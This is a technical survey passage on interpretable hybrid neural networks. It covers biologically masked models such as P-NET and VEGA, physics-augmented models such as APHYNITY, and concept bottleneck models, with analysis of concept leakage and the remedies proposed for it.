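Elmarakeby, Hwang and colleagues (2021), in *Biologically informed deep neural network for prostate cancer discovery*, describe P-NET, which predicts from the genetic changes in a prostate tumour whether it is a primary cancer or an advanced one that resists treatment. Each gene has one unit with three inputs, which record whether the gene has mutated, has extra copies or is missing. Five further layers represent 3,007 biological pathways, from narrow ones to broad processes. The wiring comes from Reactome, a public database that lists which genes belong to which pathway and which pathways belong to larger ones. Each layer computes

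y = f((M ∘ W)ᵀx + b),

where x holds the values from the layer below, W the weights, b a constant for each unit, and f a function (tanh) that keeps the result between −1 and 1. M is a mask, a table of zeros and ones, and ∘ multiplies two tables entry by entry. The mask has a 1 where Reactome lists a connection and a 0 everywhere else.

If pathway A contains genes 1 and 2, and pathway B contains genes 2 and 3, then unit A computes tanh(w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + b), and training cannot make it respond to gene 3. The mask leaves P-NET with about 71,000 weights, whereas fully connecting the same units would take more than 270 million.

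Elmarakeby and colleagues used data from 1,013 prostate cancers, 333 of which were castration-resistant, meaning they keep growing despite hormone treatment. P-NET correctly classified 83% of the tumours held back from training, with a ranking score of 0.93. It outperformed logistic regression, decision trees and support vector machines. It also had a higher average score than a fully connected network with the same number of weights at every training-set size from 100 to 811 tumours, but the difference was statistically significant only up to 500. A fully connected network with 14 million weights also did worse than P-NET. On two outside collections, P-NET correctly classified 73% of primary tumours and 80% of metastatic ones.

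These results fit the idea that knowledge can substitute for data. However, P-NET has fewer connections than a fully connected network, and those connections also follow Reactome. Having fewer weights can reduce overfitting by itself, so a comparison with fully connected networks cannot show that the biology helped. Testing that requires a comparison with networks that have the same number of connections, placed at random. If those networks predicted as well as P-NET, using named pathways would not reduce accuracy, but P-NET's accuracy would not be evidence that the names are right.

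One biological finding did get an independent check. The genes that contributed most to P-NET's predictions included well-known drivers of prostate cancer, such as *AR* and *TP53*, and also *MDM4*, whose role in treatment resistance was poorly understood. *MDM4* can block *TP53*, a gene that suppresses tumours. Elmarakeby and colleagues looked up *MDM4* in an earlier screen of 17,255 gene sequences and found that cells with too much of it tended to survive the prostate cancer drug enzalutamide. When they disabled the gene in four prostate cancer cell lines, the number of viable cells fell by about 50 to 80%. A drug that inhibits *MDM4* worked better on cells with an intact *TP53* gene, as expected if *MDM4* acts by blocking *TP53*.

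The experiments support the choice of gene but provide less evidence that the pathway layers were useful. A simple count would have shown that extra copies of *MDM4* were much more common in the resistant tumours. The pathways may have helped single out *MDM4* from many candidates, since several units related to *TP53* also ranked highly.

The mask guarantees that genes outside a pathway have no influence on its unit, but not that the unit measures the pathway's activity. If *TP53* alone predicts the outcome, training can give every other gene in a "cell cycle" unit a weight near zero, so that the unit just detects *TP53* mutations. The unit's sign is also arbitrary. Because tanh(−u) = −tanh(u), reversing the signs of the unit's constant and all the weights into and out of it leaves every prediction unchanged, so a high value can mean more activity in one trained copy of the network and less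 in another. In a CBM, the concept labels determine the sign and give the expert a value to enter when correcting a concept. P-NET doesn't allow such corrections, because nobody knows the true activity of a pathway in a particular tumour.

The pathway layers are not a strict bottleneck either, because Elmarakeby and colleagues attached a small predictor to every hidden layer and averaged the predictions to get the final answer. The gene layer therefore affects the answer without going through the pathway layers.

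Biologists interpret P-NET using importance scores, which estimate how much each unit contributes to the answer. A unit can score highly just because it has many connections, so Elmarakeby and colleagues divide the scores of unusually well-connected units by their number of connections. *Reliable interpretability of biology-inspired deep neural networks* tests the scores by retraining P-NET from different starting weights, to see whether the interpretations stay the same, and by training it on artificial control data. If no pathway in the control data is more informative than another, any pathway that still scores highly does so because of the network's wiring. The paper then corrects the scores to remove bias, which implies that the original scores partly reflected the shape of the database.

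Similar concerns had already arisen with knowledge-primed neural networks. *A systematic review of biologically-informed deep learning models for cancer* explains that every unit in these networks is a gene or protein and every connection is a documented regulatory relationship. The group that developed P-NET notes in *Simulation and empirical evaluation of biologically-informed neural network performance* that a later reusability study validated the network's robustness. But even when a network predicts reliably, its explanations can change each time someone retrains it.

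### Gene sets that explain the data

VEGA uses a mask in a model that has no answer to predict. Seninge, Anastopoulos and colleagues (2021), in *VEGA is an interpretable generative model for inferring biological network activity*, designed it for single-cell data, which record the activity of thousands of genes in each cell. VEGA is a variational autoencoder, a type of network in which an encoder compresses each cell into a short list of numbers and a decoder reconstructs the gene activity from that list. Normally these numbers have no names. In VEGA, each one represents a gene set that the user supplies, and the decoder is a single masked layer:

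x̂ = (M ∘ W)z,

where z holds the gene-set units and x̂ is the reconstructed gene activity. As *Pathway-based analyses of gene expression profiles at low doses of ionizing radiation* explains, a unit connects to a gene only if the gene is an annotated member of its pathway.

Unlike P-NET, VEGA restricts a unit's outputs rather than its inputs. VEGA's encoder has no mask, so the value of a unit labeled "hypoxia" (a shortage of oxygen) can depend on any gene in the cell. The decoder uses the unit only to reconstruct the hypoxia genes, which encourages the unit to track something those genes have in common. That might be the response to low oxygen or another process that affects the same genes. The unit's sign is again arbitrary unless the designer also forces the weights to be positive.

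Seninge and colleagues report that VEGA reproduced both known responses of particular cell types to treatment and the status of master regulators (genes that control many others). A later study, *A systematic characterization of fibroblast subtypes and heterogeneity*, used VEGA and a more conventional enrichment method to score 157,984 connective-tissue cells on 50 gene sets. Scores from both methods differed strongly between subtypes, which suggests that VEGA's units follow their gene lists. Because both methods used the same lists, this agreement cannot show that the lists describe these cells well.

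A model with a fixed mask cannot add genes that the database has left out of a set. expiMap, a 2023 model for single-cell data with a similar decoder, can add them. It can penalise the weight of each gene outside a set, so that the gene joins the set only if it improves the reconstruction by more than the penalty. Another penalty applies to all the weights of a set together and can shrink them to zero, which switches off gene sets that add too little to the reconstruction.

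expiMap can also add new units that have no gene list, and these are its free part. A penalty on statistical dependence, which the usual joint objective for a hybrid CBM lacks, keeps them from repeating the known sets. In return for this flexibility, a set's name is reliable only as a description of where the set started. Because the decoder is linear, a biologist can at least list the genes that have joined and judge whether the name still fits.

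### An equation with a learned remainder

An equation can say more than a gene list, because it fixes the form of the calculation and leaves only a few constants open, each with a physical meaning. Yin, Le Guen and colleagues (2020), in *Augmenting Physical Models with Deep Networks for Complex Dynamics Forecasting*, study systems whose state X changes over time as

dX/dt = F_p(X) + F_a(X).

APHYNITY combines an equation, F_p, that experts know to be incomplete with a neural network, F_a, that supplies whatever is missing. It trains the network together with the equation's unknown constants.

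A pendulum with friction shows why a good fit is not enough to separate the two. Its angle θ follows

θ″ = −ω² sin θ − αθ′,

where θ′ is the angular speed, θ″ is the rate at which that speed changes, ω sets the frequency of the swing and α is the strength of the friction. Suppose the expert knows only the frictionless equation θ″ = −a sin θ and wants to estimate a, whose true value is ω². Whatever value a takes, the learned term can make up the difference:

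F_a = (a − ω²) sin θ − αθ′.

With a = 0, the network supplies all of the gravity, and with a = 2ω², it cancels half of the gravity in the equation. Both versions predict the motion perfectly, so accuracy can't distinguish them, and the estimated constant has no physical meaning. The second predictor in PCBM-h can cancel the effect of the readable weights in the same way.

Yin and colleagues therefore look for the split with the smallest learned term:

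minimise ‖F_a‖, subject to F_p + F_a fitting every observed trajectory.

They prove that such a split exists if the set of permitted equations contains a closest member to any given dynamics, and that the split is unique if there is always exactly one closest member. When size means the average square over the data, both conditions hold for any set that is closed (it includes its own boundary) and convex (it includes every blend of two of its members). The frictionless equations differ only in the number a, so they form such a set if a has a small positive minimum. In practice, training minimises ‖F_a‖ + λ·(prediction error) and raises λ while errors remain, so the requirement to fit the data becomes steadily stricter.

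The unique answer may still be wrong. APHYNITY finds the permitted equation closest to the real dynamics, which has the true constant only if the missing physics does not resemble the known physics on the data. For the pendulum, the average square of F_a is smallest at

a = ω² + α · mean(θ′ sin θ) / mean(sin² θ).

Because friction makes the swings shrink, the average of θ′ sin θ is negative, and the estimate is too low. For small swings that start from rest and die out completely, the formula becomes

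a = ω² · ω² / (ω² + α²).

Weak friction hardly affects the result, but when α equals ω the method returns half the true value. In an appendix, Yin and colleagues work through a similar example and conclude that minimising the learned term recovers the true constant exactly. That conclusion holds only if the angle and the speed are uncorrelated over the data, and they are correlated when the swing decays.

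Their experiments used simulated data, so they knew the true constants. Besides the pendulum, they simulated waves that lose energy and a chemical system in which two substances spread out and react. For each system they tried a complete equation and an incomplete one that left out the friction, the damping or the reaction. The table gives the average error in the estimated constants.

| Supplied equation | Equation alone | With a learned term but no size penalty | APHYNITY |
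|---|---|---|---|
| Pendulum, incomplete | 13.2% | 4.5% | 4.0% |
| Waves, incomplete | 10.4% | 0.51% | 0.31% |
| Reaction and diffusion, incomplete | 67.6% | 8.4% | 2.3% |
| Pendulum, complete | 0.45% | 4.65% | 0.39% |
| Waves, complete | 1.38% | 0.71% | 0.70% |
| Reaction and diffusion, complete | 0.17% | 25.4% | 0.096% |

Fitting an incomplete equation alone gives poor estimates, because the fit distorts the equation's constants to make up for the missing physics. Fitting the expert part first and then freezing it, as in PCBM-h, would preserve those errors. Joint training therefore made the expert part more faithful to its meaning in these experiments. The size penalty mattered little for the incomplete pendulum equation. It mattered most for reaction and diffusion when the supplied equation was complete. Without the penalty, the network fitted part of what the equation could explain, and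 the error in the constants rose from 0.17% to 25.4%.

The remaining 4.0% error for the incomplete pendulum equation is roughly consistent with the formula above. The paper gives the pendulum's period as 6 in one place and 12 in another, and the formula gives errors of about 2% and 7% for those values.

The forecasts improved as well. On a logarithmic scale where lower is better, the pendulum error was −0.14 for the frictionless equation, −2.84 for a neural network alone, −7.86 for APHYNITY and −8.58 for the true equation. The size of the learned term also indicates how much physics the equation is missing. Its squared size fell from 132 with the frictionless equation to 8.5 when the equation included friction.

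### Beyond the range of the training data

Wehenkel, Behrmann and colleagues (2022), in *Robust Hybrid Learning With Expert Augmentation*, found that when a single hybrid model has to handle many different pendulums, it often fails on those outside its training range, even though the pendulum equation still holds for them. The model uses an encoder to estimate each pendulum's constants from a short recording, and the equation uses those constants to forecast the motion. Because the encoder has learned only from the training pendulums, its estimates become unreliable outside their range, which makes the forecasts wrong even though the equation is correct.

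Wehenkel and colleagues tested two methods, APHYNITY with an added encoder and a physics-integrated autoencoder that Takeishi and Kalousis proposed in 2021. In the autoencoder, the encoder infers both the constants of the known equation and some free numbers, and the decoder combines the equation with a neural network. The two need not simply add up. Three extra terms in the training objective keep the equation in use:

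- The first keeps the output of the full model close to what the equation would produce alone.
- The second trains part of the encoder to filter each recording into one that the equation could have produced, for example by removing the effect of friction.
- The third trains the rest of the encoder to read the constants from recordings that the equation has simulated, for which the true constants are known.

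Expert augmentation extends the use of simulated practice data to the whole model. After ordinary training, Wehenkel and colleagues freeze the decoder, including its learned term. They draw new constants from a wider range than the training data cover, combine them with free numbers inferred from the original recordings, and use the decoder to simulate new recordings. Then they retrain the encoder on both the original and simulated recordings. Since they chose the new constants themselves, they can use them as labels to train the encoder, like the concept labels in a CBM, without having to collect any.

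In the pendulum experiment, ω was between 1.5 and 3.1 in training and between 0.5 and 1.5 in testing. The table shows forecast errors outside the training range for three simulated systems, on a logarithmic scale where lower is better.

| System | APHYNITY | APHYNITY, augmented | Physics-integrated autoencoder | Autoencoder, augmented |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pendulum | −0.9 | −3.3 | −1.2 | −3.1 |
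| Electrical circuit | −2.5 | −3.0 | −2.2 | −2.1 |
| Reaction and diffusion | 1.0 | −2.9 | 0.9 | −3.5 |

Augmentation cut APHYNITY's error on the pendulum by a factor of about 11, and the autoencoder's error on reaction and diffusion by a factor of about 80. On the circuit, it helped much less, and it did not help the autoencoder at all. Wehenkel and colleagues suggest that the circuit's constants are hard to identify from a recording, which would make the decoder inaccurate and its simulated recordings less useful.

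Another experiment used videos of a real double pendulum, in which a second arm hangs from the end of the first. The models learned from the last 16 seconds of each recording, when the arms had slowed, and then forecast the faster motion of the first 12 seconds. Augmented APHYNITY forecast better than both the frictionless equation and a neural network alone, and augmentation reduced the error in the estimated speeds by up to half.

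Wehenkel and colleagues chose the range of simulated speeds from a plot that included the test data, which weakens this result. They acknowledge that too narrow a range removes the guarantee and that too broad a range can reduce accuracy. In a real application, an expert would have to choose the range by guessing how far new conditions might differ from old ones. The method also assumes that the learned term remains correct outside the training range. If friction behaves differently at high speeds, the simulated recordings will include the wrong friction.

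### A graph of permitted links between concepts

CREAM, the concept reasoning model in *Towards Reasonable Concept Bottleneck Models* (Kalampalikis, Gupta and colleagues, 2025), adds this kind of structure to a network that also has concept labels. In an ordinary CBM, any concept can affect any class, even if the link is implausible. In CREAM, an expert draws a graph of the plausible links, and masks like those in P-NET remove all the others.

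CREAM starts from the features of a frozen, trained image network. A linear layer splits these features into several numbers for each concept and a remainder for the free part. One mask determines which concepts may influence one another, and a second determines which concepts may influence each class. The values of mutually exclusive concepts, such as different colours of the same wing, must add up to 1. The model computes one free number per class from the remainder, and this number can affect only that class. Training updates all the trainable parts together using the usual weighted sum of task and concept losses, and it switches the free part off at random so that the model learns to use the concepts.

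One of their tests uses Fashion-MNIST, which contains small pictures of clothing and accessories in ten classes. The graph has eight concepts on two levels. For example, "clothes" leads to "tops", which leads to the classes T-shirt, pullover and shirt. Only the six lower-level concepts link to classes, and exactly one of them applies to each picture. The ten classes are equally common, so a predictor that knows only the true concepts can get at most six of them right, for an accuracy of 60%. A second version adds three concepts about seasons to make the concept set complete. The other tests use CUB and CelebA, a set of face photographs in which the model predicts whether a person is smiling from seven facial attributes. The table gives task accuracy.

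| Model | Fashion, 8 concepts | Fashion, 11 concepts | Birds (CUB) | Smiling (CelebA) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Network without concepts | 92.7% | 92.7% | 74.9% | 78.5% |
| Linear predictor given the true concepts | 60.0% | 100.0% | 100.0% | 84.5% |
| CBM | 91.2% | 92.0% | 73.8% | 79.3% |
| CREAM without the free part | 57.1% | 92.3% | 71.1% | 80.7% |
| CREAM | 92.4% | 92.4% | 72.9% | 80.9% |

With eight concepts, the plain CBM exceeds the ceiling by 31 points, a clear sign of leakage. CREAM without the free part stays below the ceiling, and adding the free part brings its accuracy close to that of the network without concepts. The plain CBM, which leakage makes an accidental hybrid, is about as accurate as this deliberate one, but CREAM keeps most of the unlabelled information in a separate part that a person can measure and switch off.

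Kalampalikis and colleagues removed components one at a time to find out what prevents the leakage. When they restricted only the links between concepts, accuracy without the free part was 90.3%, far above the ceiling. Making the values of exclusive concepts add up to 1 reduced it to 67.6%. Restricting the links from concepts to classes was enough by itself to reduce it to about 57%, probably because without this restriction the class "T-shirt" can draw on all the concept units, including "shoes". The "shoes" unit should be near zero for every top, but small differences in its value can still indicate whether the garment has short sleeves. With the restriction, T-shirts, pullovers and shirts depend only on "tops", so only one number could carry such information.

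That number can still carry extra information. A "tops" unit could take the value 0.90 for T-shirts and 0.99 for shirts, and both would count as correct. The mask restricts which paths information can take, but not what information travels along them. Kalampalikis and colleagues measure leakage as accuracy above the ceiling, which would not detect this as long as the model's mistakes kept its total accuracy below 60%. With a complete concept set, the ceiling is 100%, so the measure is zero whatever the units contain. Their claim that CREAM can avoid leakage therefore rests on the version of Fashion-MNIST with eight concepts.

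On CUB, the graph reduces accuracy at identifying birds. Without the free part, CREAM scores 2.7 points below a plain CBM on this task, but its concept accuracy is higher, at 85.7% compared with 80.9%. Adding the free part improves task accuracy and raises concept accuracy to 86.8%. Kalampalikis and colleagues think concept accuracy rises because training no longer trades the concept units' accuracy on their own labels for accuracy on the task. If so, a free part can help keep the concepts accurate during joint training. The units are still much less accurate than those of Koh and colleagues, who trained the image network itself and got about 97% of the bird attributes right.

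The graph's quality also depends on the knowledge used to build it. For CelebA, it contains the facial attributes that correlate most with smiling and a link from "high cheekbones" to "narrow eyes". This looks more like a record of patterns in the photographs than expert reasoning, and Kalampalikis and colleagues say they do not claim the links are causal. Users can leave relationships unrestricted when they are unsure of them, but the mask then offers no protection there.

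A sparse graph makes it easier to see where the free part is needed. On Fashion-MNIST with eight concepts, the free numbers were almost constant across pictures of trousers and across pictures of dresses, which the concepts identify completely, but varied widely for T-shirts, shirts and ankle boots. T-shirts and shirts share the single concept "tops", so an expert who has confirmed that a picture shows a top has nothing left to correct, and the choice between the two classes depends on the free numbers.

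## Training expert concepts and learned features together

CREAM's masks restrict the paths between units, but its trainable parts still learn together from a weighted sum of the task loss and the concept loss, as in most hybrid models. Training on this sum can move a concept unit's value away from a label the unit already predicts correctly, because that value also affects the model's answer. How far it moves depends on the order in which the parts learn, the weight of the concept loss, and which errors reach which units.

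### Independent, sequential and joint training

Koh and colleagues compared three ways to train a plain CBM. In independent training, the encoder g and the predictor f learn separately, both from true labels:

g minimises Σ L_concept(g(x), c), and f minimises Σ L_task(f(c), y).

The predictor sees only true concept values during training, but afterwards it receives the encoder's predictions, including the wrong ones. Sequential training reduces this mismatch. The encoder learns as before and then stays fixed, and the predictor learns from its outputs:

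f minimises Σ L_task(f(g(x)), y), with g fixed.

The predictor can now adapt to the encoder's errors, for example by giving less weight to a concept that the encoder often gets wrong. In joint training, both parts learn at once:

f and g minimise Σ [L_task(f(g(x)), y) + λ·L_concept(g(x), c)].

As λ approaches zero, joint training becomes ordinary network training, and as λ grows without limit, it approaches sequential training. The table shows the root mean square error for knees and the share of wrong predictions for birds.

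| Training | Knee grade | Knee concepts | Bird species | Bird attributes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Independent | 0.435 | 0.529 | 24.0% | 3.4% |
| Sequential | 0.418 | 0.527 | 24.3% | 3.4% |
| Joint | 0.418 | 0.543 | 19.9% | 3.1% |
| Standard network | 0.441 | – | 17.5% | – |

On the knee data, the choice of regime made little difference. On the bird data, joint training lowered the task error by about four points and the attribute error slightly. These results alone don't rule out drawbacks to joint training, because the models used a carefully chosen λ. Koh and colleagues tried several values and, among those that preserved high concept accuracy, kept the one with the best task accuracy. The chosen λ was 1 for the knees and 0.01 for the birds.

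With a concept-loss weight of 0.01 on the knee task, the concept units matched their labels less well, and replacing the predicted concepts with their true values slightly increased the error in the grade. A single weight does not suit both tasks, partly because the concept loss is a sum over concepts. Weights of 0.01 add up to 1.12 across 112 attributes, but to only 0.1 across ten knee signs.

Average concept error can also hide how widely errors are spread across photographs. Havasi, Parbhoo and Doshi-Velez (2022) repeated the bird experiment in *Addressing Leakage in Concept Bottleneck Models* and counted the photographs for which the model predicted all 112 attributes correctly. With λ = 0.1, joint training did so for 47.9% of photographs, about the same as independent training. With λ = 0.01, species accuracy hardly changed (82.1% instead of 82.7%), but only 0.1% of photographs had every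 attribute right. Koh and colleagues had found an average of only three or four wrong attributes per photograph at that weight. If the average was similar in the repetition, the errors were spread across almost every photograph, whereas with independent training about half had none.

### One gradient step

The arithmetic of a single training step shows how the task loss can damage a correct concept. Take one yes-or-no concept with the label c = 1, meaning "present". The encoder outputs a number a, called a logit, and the function σ(a) = 1/(1 + e⁻ᵃ) turns it into a probability. The predictor receives a with a weight of w = −2, so the concept counts as evidence against the answer "yes". If both losses are cross-entropies, the usual choice for yes-or-no predictions, the gradient of the joint loss with respect to a is

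λ(σ(a) − c) + w(ŷ − y).

Suppose the encoder is right, with σ(a) = 0.9, but this image is an exception to the predictor's rule. The true answer is y = 1, and the predictor gives it a probability of only ŷ = 0.3. With λ = 1, the gradient is

(0.9 − 1) + (−2)(0.3 − 1) = −0.1 + 1.4 = +1.3.

Gradient descent moves a against the gradient, so a falls and the model becomes less confident in a concept that is present. The gradient from the concept label has the opposite sign but is only a fourteenth as large, so λ would have to exceed 14 to reverse the step.

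If everything else in the model stayed the same, repeated steps would lower a until the two terms cancelled. With λ = 1, this happens when the probability of the concept is about 0.71 and ŷ has risen to about 0.85. The concept still counts as present, so concept accuracy does not reveal the change. With λ = 0.01, the probability ends at about 0.26, so the concept now counts as absent.

In real training, other parameters change too. The same error makes the weight w less negative, which is the better correction if the predictor's rule is wrong. The encoder also processes other images, and their labels can counteract the error's effect on the encoder. In independent and sequential training, the task error can change only the predictor.

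A free unit that feeds into the answer with weight v has the gradient v(ŷ − y), with no concept-label term. Once the free units have brought ŷ close to y, the term w(ŷ − y) in a concept unit's gradient is almost zero, and the concept label again determines the direction of the step. A free part can therefore help keep the concepts accurate, which is consistent with CREAM's higher concept accuracy when its free part is switched on. But the joint loss updates both kinds of unit from the start, so the answer error also moves the concept units early in training.

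### Two kinds of leakage

A small distortion can carry a lot of information. Suppose a model must classify equal numbers of cats and dogs using only the concept "tail". All the animals have tails, so the true concept label is always "present" and can't distinguish the species. If the encoder outputs 0.7 for cats and 0.9 for dogs, every concept prediction is correct, but a predictor with a threshold at 0.8 can identify every animal. Havasi and colleagues describe a version with two concepts, in which the encoder rates "fur" slightly above "tail" for cats and slightly below it for dogs.

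Espinosa Zarlenga distinguishes two forms of leakage. Write Cᵢ for the true label of concept i and Ĉᵢ for the model's representation of it. Task leakage occurs when the representation holds more information about the answer than the label does:

I(Ĉᵢ; Y) > I(Cᵢ; Y).

In the example, the left side is one bit and the right side is zero. Leakage between concepts occurs when the representation holds more information about a different concept j than the label does:

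I(Ĉᵢ; Cⱼ) > I(Cᵢ; Cⱼ).

The formula in his paper uses the same concept i throughout. As written, the condition could never hold, because nothing can carry more information about a label than the label itself. A figure in the paper shows that he means another concept.

*Tree-Based Leakage Inspection and Control in Concept Bottleneck Models* (2024) instead defines leakage for the whole layer, as I(Y; Ĉ | C) = H(Y|C) − H(Y|Ĉ, C). This is how much the model's scores reduce the uncertainty about Y that remains once the true concepts are known. Since the model computes its scores from the image, this leakage can't exceed I(Y;X|C), the information about Y that is in the image but missing from the concept set. It is at most 0.29 bits for the 100 patients, and zero for a complete set such as the bird attributes. With a complete set, a single unit can still reveal more about the species than its own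 attribute does, so the same model can have leakage under one definition and none under the other.

Joint training encourages the cat-and-dog code. If the encoder outputs 0.9 for every animal, the average concept loss is −ln 0.9, or 0.105. Using 0.7 for cats raises it to 0.231, but the task loss can then fall from 0.693 (ln 2, the loss from guessing) to nearly zero. The code therefore lowers the total loss whenever λ is below about 5.5. A larger λ narrows the gap between the two outputs but does not remove the incentive. The encoder could use 0.89 and 0.91, which would barely change the concept loss, and the predictor could multiply the difference by a larger weight. Eliminating the code requires making such small differences unusable, for example by adding noise or limiting the weights.

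### Leakage without joint training

Leakage can occur even when the encoder is trained first, so joint training is not its only cause. Mahinpei and colleagues tested this on the task of telling odd handwritten digits from even ones, using two concepts, "is a four" and "is a five". They removed all fours and fives from the data, so both concept labels were always "absent" and a predictor that received the labels could only guess. They trained the encoder and fixed it, and a predictor then trained on its outputs was right 69% of the time.

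The encoder had learned nothing about odd and even numbers. Its outputs depend on where an image lies relative to the encoder's boundary for each concept, so they preserve some of the variation among images. The score for "four" had a correlation of −0.72 with the direction of greatest variation, and a model could predict odd or even from that direction alone with 86% accuracy.

Even meaningless concepts can be useful in this way, so high task accuracy is not evidence that the concepts are relevant to the task. Mahinpei and colleagues drew random planes through the space of pixel values and labelled each image by which side it fell on. With 100 such concepts, a predictor using the encoder's scores told odd digits from even ones with 92.4% accuracy, compared with 99% for a network that used the pixels directly. A predictor given the true yes-or-no labels instead of the scores reached 78.3%.

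They also tested the remedy that hybrid models rely on, a free unit for what the concepts leave out. They jointly trained three models on the toy task in which the answer is "yes" when at least two of three independent concepts hold. With one concept missing and no free unit, the model's ranking score was 0.999, well above the maximum of 0.875 possible from the two true labels alone, so the two concept units must have carried information about the missing concept. The table shows how well each of these units predicted that concept, where 0.5 is no better than chance.

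| Model | Unit for concept 1 | Unit for concept 2 |
|---|---|---|
| All three concepts labelled | 0.64 | 0.66 |
| Third concept missing | 0.75 | 0.74 |
| Third concept missing, one free unit added | 0.68 | 0.69 |

Mahinpei and colleagues conclude that a free unit does not prevent leakage. The table supports this but also shows that the free unit removed more than half of the increase caused by the missing concept. Some leakage between concepts remained even when all three had labels.

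They also report that the free unit did not consistently align with the missing concept, since its score for that concept was 0.4 ± 0.4 across runs. But a free unit's sign is arbitrary, and a score near 0 means that the unit ranks the cases in nearly the reverse order, which is as informative as a score near 1. If the ±0.4 is a standard deviation, most scores must have been close to 0 or 1, so the unit probably did learn the missing concept in many runs, but sometimes with the sign reversed. An expert would then have to check each trained model to find out whether a high value means that the concept is present or absent.

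Leakage can improve task accuracy without lowering concept accuracy, so detecting it takes a separate test. *If Concept Bottlenecks are the Question, are Foundation Models the Answer?* (2025) proposes training two simple classifiers to predict the answer, one from the true concepts and one from the predicted concepts, starting with the concepts that correlate least with the answer. If the classifier trained on predicted concepts predicts the answer much better, those concepts contain information that their labels do not.

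### A penalty on everything except the concept

Almudévar, Hernández-Lobato and Ortega (2025), in *There Was Never a Bottleneck in Concept Bottleneck Models*, trace the problem to the training objective. The concept loss rewards a unit for containing all the information about its concept but does not penalise it for containing anything else. In the worst case, a unit could encode the entire image and still minimise the concept loss.

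Their remedy, the minimal concept bottleneck model (MCBM), adds a penalty that is low only when the concept's label is enough to predict the unit's value. For a yes-or-no concept, the target t is +3 when the concept is present and −3 when it is absent. The encoder adds random noise with a variance of one to its output a, and the penalty is

γ·(a − t)²/2.

In the gradient example, a is about 2.2, so the penalty adds γ(2.2 − 3), or −0.8γ, to the gradient. A γ of about 1.6 is enough to reverse the step, compared with a λ of 14 for the concept loss. The concept loss is low for any large value of a, whereas the penalty pulls all images with the concept towards the same number. The noise also makes small differences harder to use. Because the target is a specific number, an expert who corrects the concept knows what value to enter.

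To measure leakage, Almudévar and colleagues left some properties of each image out of the concept set. They trained one classifier to predict these hidden properties from the true concepts and another to predict them from the true concepts together with the model's units. Leakage is the share of the uncertainty about a hidden property that the units remove. In MPI3D and Shapes3D, two sets of pictures of simple objects, the task is to name the object's shape, and the concepts carry little information about it. The other tests used CIFAR-10 with 64 of 143 attributes as concepts and CUB with twelve attribute groups. Each cell gives leakage followed by task accuracy, both in per cent.

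| Model | MPI3D | Shapes3D | CIFAR-10 | CUB |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Network without concepts | 35.0 / 100.0 | 45.5 / 100.0 | 19.8 / 72.1 | 3.8 / 77.4 |
| CBM | 28.1 / 99.9 | 18.1 / 100.0 | 18.5 / 73.8 | 3.8 / 77.6 |
| CEM | 43.2 / 100.0 | 15.8 / 100.0 | 27.2 / 73.1 | 3.9 / 77.5 |
| MCBM, low γ | 10.7 / 92.7 | 2.5 / 100.0 | 18.0 / 72.4 | 3.4 / 78.3 |
| MCBM, medium γ | 6.7 / 46.0 | 0.2 / 32.2 | 18.1 / 70.8 | 2.8 / 77.4 |
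| MCBM, high γ | 0.0 / 24.9 | 0.0 / 30.1 | 17.6 / 70.5 | 2.4 / 73.5 |

The plain CBM's results on MPI3D and Shapes3D strongly support the argument. It predicted every concept correctly and identified the shape almost perfectly, even though the true concepts hardly help with that task. With a high γ, shape accuracy fell to 25–30%, close to that of models with strictly yes-or-no concepts on the same tasks. Almudévar and colleagues do not consider this a defect, because the lost accuracy came from information that the concepts were not supposed to carry.

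The penalty had much less effect on photographs. On CIFAR-10, even a high γ reduced leakage only from 18.5% to 17.6%, and it lowered task accuracy by 3.3 points. On CUB, the penalty removed about a third of the leakage but lowered task accuracy by 4.1 points and concept accuracy from 96.3% to 95.8%. Almudévar and colleagues acknowledge that removing leakage completely remains difficult for varied images.

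On Shapes3D, their leakage measure covers the hidden properties, the colours of the floor and the wall, but not the shape, which the model has to name. The units could therefore encode the shape without raising the score. With a low γ, the measured leakage was only 2.5%, but the model still named every shape correctly. Low leakage on the chosen properties thus does not guarantee that the units contain only their concepts.

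The obvious next step for a hybrid model is to apply the penalty to the concept units and add a free unit without the penalty to hold the missing information. Almudévar and colleagues suggest this as future work but do not test it.

### Hard concepts and their correlations

Another remedy is to limit the information a concept unit can pass on. In the joint bird model of Koh and colleagues, the predictor received logits, which can take any value. When they gave it probabilities instead, the species error rose from 19.9% to 22.4%. A hard concept is more restrictive because it passes on only 0 or 1. Scores of 0.7 and 0.9 both become 1, which removes the cat-and-dog code.

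Havasi and colleagues trained hard CBMs with the independent method. For a new image, the encoder gives a probability for each concept. The model draws 200 combinations of zeros and ones from these probabilities and averages the resulting answers, so the final answer still reflects the encoder's uncertainty.

Hard CBMs tend to be less accurate than soft ones. *Measuring Leakage in Concept-Based Methods* (2025) attributes this to the encoder and predictor being unable to influence each other during training. Havasi and colleagues add that concepts may be missing and that the encoder predicts each concept separately. Suppose an animal has either fur or scales, and the encoder gives each a probability of 0.5. Sampling them separately gives the animal both in a quarter of cases and neither in another quarter. A hard predictor receives these impossible combinations, while a soft predictor can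 learn how the two scores are related.

Their autoregressive encoder avoids these combinations by predicting the concepts one after another. The probability of each concept depends on the image and on the values already drawn:

p(c|x) = Πₖ p(cₖ | x, c₁, …, cₖ₋₁).

Once the model has sampled "fur", it can give "scales" a probability near zero. Havasi and colleagues tested this on CUB and on hospital records, where the task was to predict a score from 0 to 15 used to warn of a patient's deterioration. They derived the 22 hospital concepts, such as "severe fever", by applying rules to the measurements. In the table, "all concepts" is the share of cases in which the model predicted every concept correctly.

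| Model | Birds, all concepts | Birds, answer | Hospital, all concepts | Hospital, answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Soft, independent | 48.1% | 72.8% | 38.7% | 45.9% |
| Soft, joint, λ = 0.1 | 47.9% | 82.7% | 35.6% | 48.0% |
| Hard | 68.0% | 79.5% | 38.7% | 46.6% |
| Hard, autoregressive | 81.4% | 81.7% | 41.0% | 48.5% |

The hard model scored 3.2 points lower than joint training on the birds and 1.4 lower on the hospital task, and the autoregressive encoder recovered most or all of the difference. The bird comparison is not entirely fair, because the soft independent model trained for 60 passes over the data, the hard model for 150 and the autoregressive model for 200. The extra training probably accounts for much of the gap between the soft model, which gets all the attributes right for 48.1% of photographs, and the hard model, which does so for 68.0%. Leakage cannot explain that gap, because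 the two encoders learn from the same loss. On the hospital task, all of these models trained for 20 passes, and the gain from the autoregressive encoder was smaller but clearer. Training it takes about seven times as long as training a soft model on the hospital task and about five times as long on the birds.

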